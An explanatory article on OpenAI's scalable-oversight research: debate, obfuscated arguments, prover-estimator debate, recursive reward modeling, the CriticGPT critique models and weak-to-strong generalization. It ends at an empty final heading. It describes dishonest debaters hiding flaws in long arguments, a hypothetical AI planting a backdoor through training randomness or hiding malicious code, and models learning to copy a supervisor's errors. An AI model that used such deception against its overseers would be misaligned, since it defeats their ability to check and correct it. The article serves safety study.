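# OpenAI's move from AI safety via debate to critique models and weak-to-strong generalization

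## The 2018 debate proposal and the problem of obfuscated arguments

AI safety via debate is a method of training AI systems in which two systems argue over a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) so that people could supervise answers they could not check alone. OpenAI kept working on that problem, but most of what it published afterwards was about models that write critiques of an answer for a human evaluator, or strong models that learn from a weaker supervisor's labels. Before that later work, OpenAI's researchers ran experiments with human debaters and encountered the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they could not fix.

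### Where human ratings stop working

Companies commonly shape a language model's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The result can only be as good as the ratings. In *Writeup*, their early-2020 account of OpenAI's debate research, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the flat video clip the evaluators watched. They compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and wrong answers.

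Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI on tasks too hard or too long for them to check unaided. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by asking what help a judge would need as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labeling a photograph. There are others they can't demonstrate but can still judge, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. For harder tasks, they can't judge the result because its flaw is too subtle, so they need something to point the flaw out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so they need something to point that out too. Debate turns this potentially endless series of objections into a game.

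### How the game works

Both agents see a question. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same, so neither agent has to defend a falsehood. The agents then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. After training the agent can simply answer, with no debate. (For tasks made up of actions, the proposal was one debate per action.)

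The standard example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent has nothing to add that it expects would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because that would concede that Bali beat Alaska, and she would lose.

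The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by task and judge.

A judge has reason to trust a single line of argument if both agents are strong. The full case for preferring Bali is a tree containing every point, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies, which is too much for anyone to read. But strong agents pick their best move at every branch, so if the losing agent had a better reply elsewhere in the tree, it would have used it. Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and learn something about the opening from that.

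### NP, PSPACE and counting primes

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate could reach in principle by replacing the human judge with a simple computer program and using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A computation counts as quick here if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge working alone can settle only questions it can answer quickly, a class called P. If an agent can give the judge evidence, the judge can also settle questions in NP, whose answers are quick to check even if they are slow to find, as with a sudoku. If a second agent can respond, the judge can settle whether the first has a move that survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another layer of move and reply. If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, optimal play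 lets the judge settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows the mechanism. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob knows that the upper half, 9 to 16, has only two, so he challenges that half. Alice must now split her three, and she claims one in 9 to 12 and two in 13 to 16. Bob challenges 13 to 16. After two more splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. Narrowing 16 numbers to one took four halvings. A range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, too many for anyone to check one by one, would take a hundred, and the judge would still only have to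 do some addition and test one number.

At every halving, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. He always does in the theorem, because it assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and play optimally. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Another gap between the theorem and a training method is that the theorem guarantees a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They model training as a long series of debates in which the agents see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. They construct cases where the agents would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*.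 In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels directly, *k* wrong labels add only a little more than *k* mistakes. So debate may need a more reliable judge than ordinary training does, even though it is meant for questions that judges find hard.

Human judges also start with opinions. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. They could say only that debate should work above some threshold of judging skill, and they left it to experiments to test whether people are above it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which accounts for what judges believed before the debate, provides some encouraging evidence that human judges correct themselves. The weaker AI judges did not, and many debate experiments use such a model in place of a person.

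### The experiment with digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two players saw the whole image, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. At the start, one player claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to support their claims. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

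| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player's win rate in debate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |

Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. In a harder version, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest player won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which was still better than random pixels but by much less.

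The experiment leaves out most of what makes debate difficult. The pixels that players revealed were guaranteed to be accurate, whereas sentences can be false, vague or irrelevant. The players also learned nothing, because a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. OpenAI trained no natural-language debaters for the paper, but its staff did play an informal game in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could say anything, but each could reveal one real pixel. According to OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the honest side tended to win. Researchers have since trained language models through debate, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves the extension to "fuzzy" tasks to future work. These tasks have no automatic score, and oversight would be most valuable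 there.

### Human debaters and physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team tried the debate game with people in every role. Debaters who understood a physics problem stood in for advanced AI, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer to a judge who did not understand the problem. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. They set the bar high because honesty in theory has a systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge would not have shown.

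Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded with a structured format in which each debater broke an argument into a few short claims and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim.

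This showed that a dishonest debater could exploit an ambiguous term by choosing whichever meaning suited the challenge. For example, a debater might argue that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but the water does not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor its definition to what came later. This is easy to arrange with AI debaters, but human debaters had to approximate it, for instance by going back and replaying part of the debate in good faith.

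One problem remained after these repairs. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction the two must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which ties faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she could not say where it went wrong.

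### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, posted in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments as a general strategy. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can find in reasonable time. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one.

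To build such an argument for a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new statement each time, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, still with only one false, and a debate that follows a single path has about one chance in a thousand of reaching it. The opponent is in the position Bob would be in during the prime-counting game if he didn't know which half to challenge.

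The best-known example also involves primes. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick procedure that can show a number is composite without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and that none lies above it. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one, for any X, could factor RSA-2048, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that some step in the proof of the test is wrong and that it is hard to tell which.

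Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is fairly easy to check, so failing to find a mistake in it is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. The physics arguments worried them more, because there the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had about thirty nodes each, with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any of a large number of nodes could invalidate the whole argument. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side at the bottom of the tree.

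The evidence comes from one small team's experience with one kind of question, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the underlying worry years earlier, but the experiments showed that people arguing in ordinary language could produce obfuscated arguments often, and for every physics question the team was studying.

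Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if checking random steps would reveal any flaw, which means the argument must be either short enough or so robust that it stays correct unless many steps fail. For agents with realistic computing power, this reduces the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to roughly MA, the class of questions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly. Much expert knowledge has no such proof. Experts reason with compact concepts built up from experience, and spelling these out for a layperson can make the argument vastly longer. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the same holds for AI systems, where a computation that is short in the system's own terms can be too long to produce in steps a person can judge.

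### Leike's reply

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, did not think obfuscated arguments were a decisive problem. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defended recursive reward modeling, a related method in which AI assistants help people evaluate increasingly hard tasks. In the primality example, Leike argued, an assistant can explain how primality tests work, and a person can accept the result as sufficient evidence. He took more seriously the case of a model with a reliable hunch that it cannot support. There, he argued, the assistant points out that the evidence is missing and people reject the work, whether the hunch was correct or a cover for sabotage. People may then have to use a less efficient solution or do the task themselves. Leike thought this was acceptable for an AI system that does alignment research, because such a system would not have to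 compete in a market with less careful ones.

This rule works for a claim with no support. But every step of an obfuscated argument appears to have support, so the rule would have to be stricter and reject any argument that depends on too many steps for anyone to check in full. That would be safe, but it would also reject the long honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wanted to save.

The disagreement seems to be about how much oversight needs to achieve. Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that could draw out anything a model knows, while Leike wanted one good enough to supervise alignment research. In July 2023 he wrote that he did not really understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been good reason to expect debate or related methods to scale indefinitely, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle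 to supervising alignment research for a while. How often they come up in practice is still an open question.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal answer by changing the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she is wrong.

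Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both agents know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

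Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with suitable estimates always exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided that she splits each claim into a small number of parts. Their proof does not give a way to train him, since the procedure that constructs his estimates needs access to the true answers. The guarantee that an honest Alice wins has further conditions:

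- Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims correctly.
- The human judgments at the bottom of the debate must be right.
- The argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so is stable, with ρ equal to 4. A proof with a hundred steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable loses, even when she is right. The other half of the result, that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice, holds only on average over many questions, but it does not require stability, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true claims. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found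 and fixed an error in the main theorem of the first preprint.

The long, honest physics arguments from 2020 seem unstable, since a mistake in any of their many steps could invalidate the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate therefore stops the dishonest debater from winning but doesn't help the honest debater win with arguments like these.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol with stronger guarantees for the same class of arguments. Bob can either pick a subclaim to pursue or win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when there is no majority, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching an error by checking a random paper she cites. If she claims that 50 out of 99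 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument instead. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, whatever the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol treats human judgment as a black box, something that answers questions and reveals nothing else, it cannot find the flaw with substantially fewer questions than theirs needs. For an argument in which every step has to hold, the number of questions needed is about the size of the entire argument tree. To do better, a protocol would have to use some further knowledge of how human judgments relate to one another, which no theoretical work on debate has yet done.

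## Recursive reward modeling and critique models

Recursive reward modeling, the method Leike was defending, came from DeepMind, where he worked before he joined OpenAI. He and his coauthors published it in November 2018, six months after the debate proposal. The method uses AI assistants to help people evaluate hard tasks. The simplest of these assistants is a critique model, or critic, which points out flaws in an output in plain language. OpenAI published papers on critics in 2022 and 2024.

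### Assistants that help people evaluate

Recursive reward modeling starts with ordinary RLHF, in which an agent learns from people's ratings of its results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending this to results that people can't rate unaided, such as machine code or the effects of putting a new gene into an ecosystem. The trained agent helps people rate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them rate a third, and so on.

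One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel means reading all of it, which is slow and expensive. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so people can train the assistants by rating their work directly. A person then uses the assistants' reports to rate the novel.

The list of things to check has to be complete. If nobody checks whether a story's ending makes sense, the agent has no reason to write one that does. Leike and his coauthors suggested having one agent propose the list and another point out what it omits. They left open whether small mistakes by one assistant would cause larger ones in the agent it helps to train. If errors stay bounded, the case for trusting the whole chain resembles a proof by induction, in which the first agent is sound and each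 sound agent helps people train another sound one.

They also thought debate needed more evidence on whether telling the truth is easier than lying when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Recursive reward modeling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. If evaluation is not easier, an assistant that helps people check a task has a job as hard as the task itself. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers, where there is nothing to inspect, but argued that it holds if the person also asks for an explanation.

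Leike later offered academic peer review as evidence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write, and its reviewers together spend about twelve hours on it. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each rejected most papers at random would also agree often, and committees that agree could have overlooked the same flaw.

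The premise is most doubtful when the author of the work is trying to deceive. Leike gave the example of a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He also noted that if suspicious code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

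### The same logical form as debate

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, set recursive reward modeling beside a short form of debate with only two steps, an answer and one critique of it. They compared what each training method asks of people and what it rewards:

| Method | What people provide | What the answering model learns to produce |
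|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example answers | Answers like a person's |
| RLHF | Ratings of answers | Answers in which people find no flaws |
| Two-step debate | Rulings on critiques | Answers with no critique that people accept as valid |
| Two-step recursive reward modeling | Rulings on critiques, and ratings of answers made with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaws, even with a critic's help |

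Both two-step methods look for an answer *x* such that, for every critique *y*, the person still accepts *x*. In logical notation this is ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), where φ is the person's verdict. Problems of this form are one level above NP. Adding critiques of critiques raises both methods by another level, so complexity theory gives no reason to prefer either.

In two-step debate, the person judges only the critique, and the answer passes if the critique fails. In recursive reward modeling, the person reads the critique and then rates the answer itself. Suppose a summary gets a date wrong, but the critic complains only about a comma that is correct. The summary passes under the debate rule, while a person rating the summary can still notice the wrong date. If the critic instead correctly points out a trivial comma error in a good summary, the summary fails under the debate rule, while a rater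 can decide that the error hardly matters.

The drawback of the extra freedom is that the person still has to judge the whole answer. That may be impossible for a very long answer, even if the person might still be able to rule on one specific complaint about it.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested the first step by checking whether a critic helps people find flaws. The task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. OpenAI's contractors wrote summaries and critiques, and the team trained one language model to imitate both, so the model could use the same information to criticize a summary as it used to write one.

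Contractors then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws, and the share of the model's own summaries in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but contractors found more serious ones too.

People who see eight critiques may accept bad ones. To test this, the team had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the critic did not lead people to accept many more bad critiques.

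This is good evidence that critiques help people find flaws, but finding flaws is only part of rating an answer. The team had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two answers, which is closer to what RLHF needs. Human-written critiques improved those choices, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise, and the team dropped the experiment. A person could also check the summaries in about ten minutes at most, whereas oversight needs help with work that people can't check at all.

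### Flaws a model detects but does not name

A critic is only useful if it reports the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared the critic with a discriminator, a model that scores how likely an answer is to contain a flaw but gives no explanation. The discriminator-critique gap is the amount by which a model's ability to detect that an answer is flawed exceeds its ability to describe the flaw.

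To measure the gap between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to critique them, OpenAI researchers had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the discriminator's scores. In the second, the model criticized each answer, a person rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism won. The gap is positive if the discriminator's scores pick better answers than the critiques do.

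On summarization, the gap was positive and stayed about the same as models got larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to fault, but their ability to detect flaws improved about as much. On artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. A negative gap is possible because a person, or a program with the right answers, checks the critiques, so the critic can benefit from guessing.

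Leike explained why the gap matters in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He said that if a model hid malicious code in a program, a copy of it should be able to recognize the code, and a small gap would give people some confidence that the copy would report it. Leike had earlier called the measured gap surprisingly small, but found it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

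The gap can be positive even when a model isn't withholding a flaw. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the discriminator might recognize a contractor's writing style and predict that this person tends to make mistakes. No critique could express that, because it isn't a flaw in the summary.

A small gap between the critiques and the discriminator can also be misleading. Filan worried that training might produce critiques that merely sound right to people and a discriminator that detects whatever people think is a flaw, so that the two would agree closely but both be wrong. Leike agreed that this was one of the main questions to answer. He proposed training a deliberately deceptive model and measuring how often the oversight method caught it.

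### A small test of two-step debate

An appendix to the 2022 paper contains a little-noticed test of debate. Saunders and colleagues took pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and compared two methods of picking the honest one. The direct method used the discriminator's score. In the debate method, the model wrote several critiques of each summary, kept the one most likely to persuade a judge, and counted the summary as bad if that critique was strong.

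The debate method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never matched the discriminator and seemed to level off below it. The paper concludes that simple two-step debate would probably work worse than ordinary RLHF on this task.

These debates used a model's prediction of whether people would find a critique helpful in place of a human judge. This may have favored petty but correct complaints over serious ones. The team thought that a model trained to predict how serious a complaint is would do better, and that larger models might change the result.

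The task also favored the discriminator, which learned from people's direct judgments of summaries. People can judge summaries fairly well, and their mistakes may come from occasional carelessness, which averages out over enough data. Debate should help more where people make the same mistake every time, because a discriminator trained on their judgments would learn the mistake. The test also stopped after one critique, so the side defending a good summary could not answer a petty or false complaint, which is the purpose of later rounds in a debate.

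The result does show a practical disadvantage of two-step debate, which needs a reliable automatic judge of critiques before it works at all. In recursive reward modeling, a person can look through several critiques, ignore the bad ones and benefit from a good one, so a mediocre critic is useful sooner.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. The paper also shows CriticGPT reviewing ChatGPT's answer to a test question from an earlier study of insecure code. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, which would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir2", and CriticGPT pointed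 out the flaw.

For most of the training data, contractors added a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT, described it as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least some of the time. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew of one real bug and could see which critiques had found it. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

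A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also invents more. The team controlled this trade-off with a search. The critic starts a critique in several ways, the search keeps the versions that the reward model scores highest, and the critic has to add another comment to each. Four rounds produce 28 candidates. The search then adds a bonus for each problem listed to the reward-model score and chooses the candidate with the highest total. A larger bonus gives longer critiques that cover more but contain more false alarms.

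Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on planted ones. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. Their critiques lost mainly because they contained fewer comments, and sometimes because the reviewers did not know the software library involved.

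The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, since CriticGPT trained mainly on planted bugs. But a person had already caught every natural bug in the test, so the figure is weak evidence about bugs that people miss. A separate test on ChatGPT training data gives some evidence about those. The team ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique found a serious one 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of that difference arises because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

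CriticGPT still invented bugs and raised petty objections much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique did both less often than CriticGPT alone, and wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

In one experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help people identify correct code. Contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspected the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but gave the critic only one attempt at each. An agent that searches for work that will pass review would have the same advantage over a critic that reads the work once.

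The team also trained discriminators to detect planted bugs. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. Leike had told Filan that training a discriminator should extract whatever information a model has about a flaw, because the training can adjust every part of the model. This result is evidence against that claim and makes the discriminator-critique gap a less reliable measure of what a critic leaves out. The team left the gap to future work.

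The experiments used short code that fit in one file. The team did not study bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain in a comment. They also did not train a coding model on critic-assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases.

### Why the published work moved to critiques

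Changes in personnel are part of the explanation. The three people who wrote the debate proposal had all left OpenAI by early 2021. Leike joined at about that time, after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, and he co-wrote both critique papers. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone decided against debate.

There is better evidence that the models' limits were a reason for the shift. In July 2023 Leike answered questions under *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a LessWrong forum post about OpenAI's new alignment team. His best guess was that researchers had lost interest in toy tasks and human-only experiments, while language models were not yet good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. OpenAI had tried a little more in the early days of GPT-4. In the same discussion Christiano, who had favored a different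 approach, regretted using GPT-3 to work on methods that break tasks into parts, because it was too early.

Critiques worked better than Leike had expected, and he wrote in 2022 that the summarization results had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. The two-step debate test may have reinforced his optimism, but it can't have caused the initial choice to work on critiques, since it used models and data the team had already built for them.

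The CriticGPT team also wanted a more realistic setting. Most debate experiments with language models used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judge had not read. McAleese and colleagues called this a "toy setting" that had been valuable early on, but argued that oversight methods now had to be shown to work on real tasks. Code also suited OpenAI because the company hoped to automate alignment research, much of which is programming.

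There is less evidence that obfuscated arguments drove the change. Christiano considered them a large part of what would stop debate from scaling indefinitely, but he did not think they had shaped most researchers' priorities.

OpenAI had not ruled out debate either. Leike wrote in the same 2023 discussion that it planned to continue with "these directions", apparently meaning debate and recursive reward modeling, which he then discussed together. A year later, the CriticGPT paper still listed debate among the interactive methods that might be substantially stronger than a single critique.

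## Training strong models on weak supervision

Debate and critique models are both meant to make the human supervisor's judgments more accurate. Weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI published in December 2023, is meant to work even when those judgments are flawed. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and aim for it to outperform the supervisor.

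This can work because a large model has already learned a lot in pretraining, when it is trained to predict huge amounts of text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a model able to write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to show the model which task to do, not how to do it. The risk is that the model instead learns to predict what the supervisor would say.

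Burns and colleagues belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They thought earlier research lacked an experiment in which the supervisor was much weaker than the model, and they wanted to run one. Work on debate and recursive reward modeling addressed superhuman models, but mostly in theory or on toy problems. In experiments with real people, such as the one with summary critiques, the models being supervised were not superhuman.

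### A small model in the supervisor's place

Their solution was to replace the human with a small language model:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model's score and the large model's best score that training on weak labels closes:

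PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (best score − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the large model gets 90% after training on correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

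These experiments need no human participants and work with any pair of models, so researchers can run many of them quickly. Debate is harder to study with a very weak supervisor. In a LessWrong post comparing the two approaches, Ansh pointed out that a GPT-2-level model can supply labels but is far too weak to take part in a scheme like debate.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, in which each question had two possible answers. They also tested them on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, and on reward modeling, where it had to predict which ChatGPT responses people preferred.

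| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest models | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on unlabeled conversations |

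Large models nearly always did better than their supervisors, even though nothing in the training was designed to make them do so. But the method did worst on reward modeling, the task closest to its intended use. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. The chess results are also discouraging because, with the same supervisor, larger models recovered less of the performance gap.

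The confidence loss produced the most striking improvement. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is ordinarily higher when the model's prediction disagrees with the label. The team added a term that rewards the model for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction contradicts the label. If the small model labels a film review positive but the large model leans towards negative, the label pulls the large model towards positive, while the added term pushes it to commit to negative. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the added term raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller models, whose own predictions are less reliable.

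For chess, the team closed the gap in stages, with the small model supervising a somewhat larger one, which then supervised a larger one still, much as recursive reward modeling builds a chain of assistants. This helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, the best method was to train the large model on the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred, before giving it the weak labels. This added roughly 10 to 20 points. No method worked well on all three tasks.

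### Why the results may be too optimistic

Whether a model can do better than its supervisor depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a correctly labeled dataset. A model trained on the resulting labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the researchers set up the task so that the model could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, it did little better than the supervisor.

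A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, since it will have read a lot of human writing. The models in these experiments had no practice at predicting the mistakes of small models, and the larger ones copied fewer of them. To test the extreme case, the team added a sentence stating the small model's answer to every language question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is a worst case, since a real supervisor's opinion wouldn't appear in the question, but it shows that the confidence loss gives little protection when copying is easy.

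The other concern is that the pretraining text probably included correct human answers to similar questions. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text, so it could be harder to bring out. The conference version of the paper (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that the method doesn't depend on such text. When AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervised a newer vision model pretrained without labels, the newer model still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

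Training for too long can also reduce accuracy. When the large model was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would help, but finding it requires correct labels, which nobody would have for superhuman work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It proves limits on the strong model's error that depend on the weak model's accuracy and how well the weak model's confidence matches it, and it warns against training the strong model too much on weak labels. Better supervision should therefore still help, and debate and critiques are ways to provide it.

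### Leike's case for combining the methods

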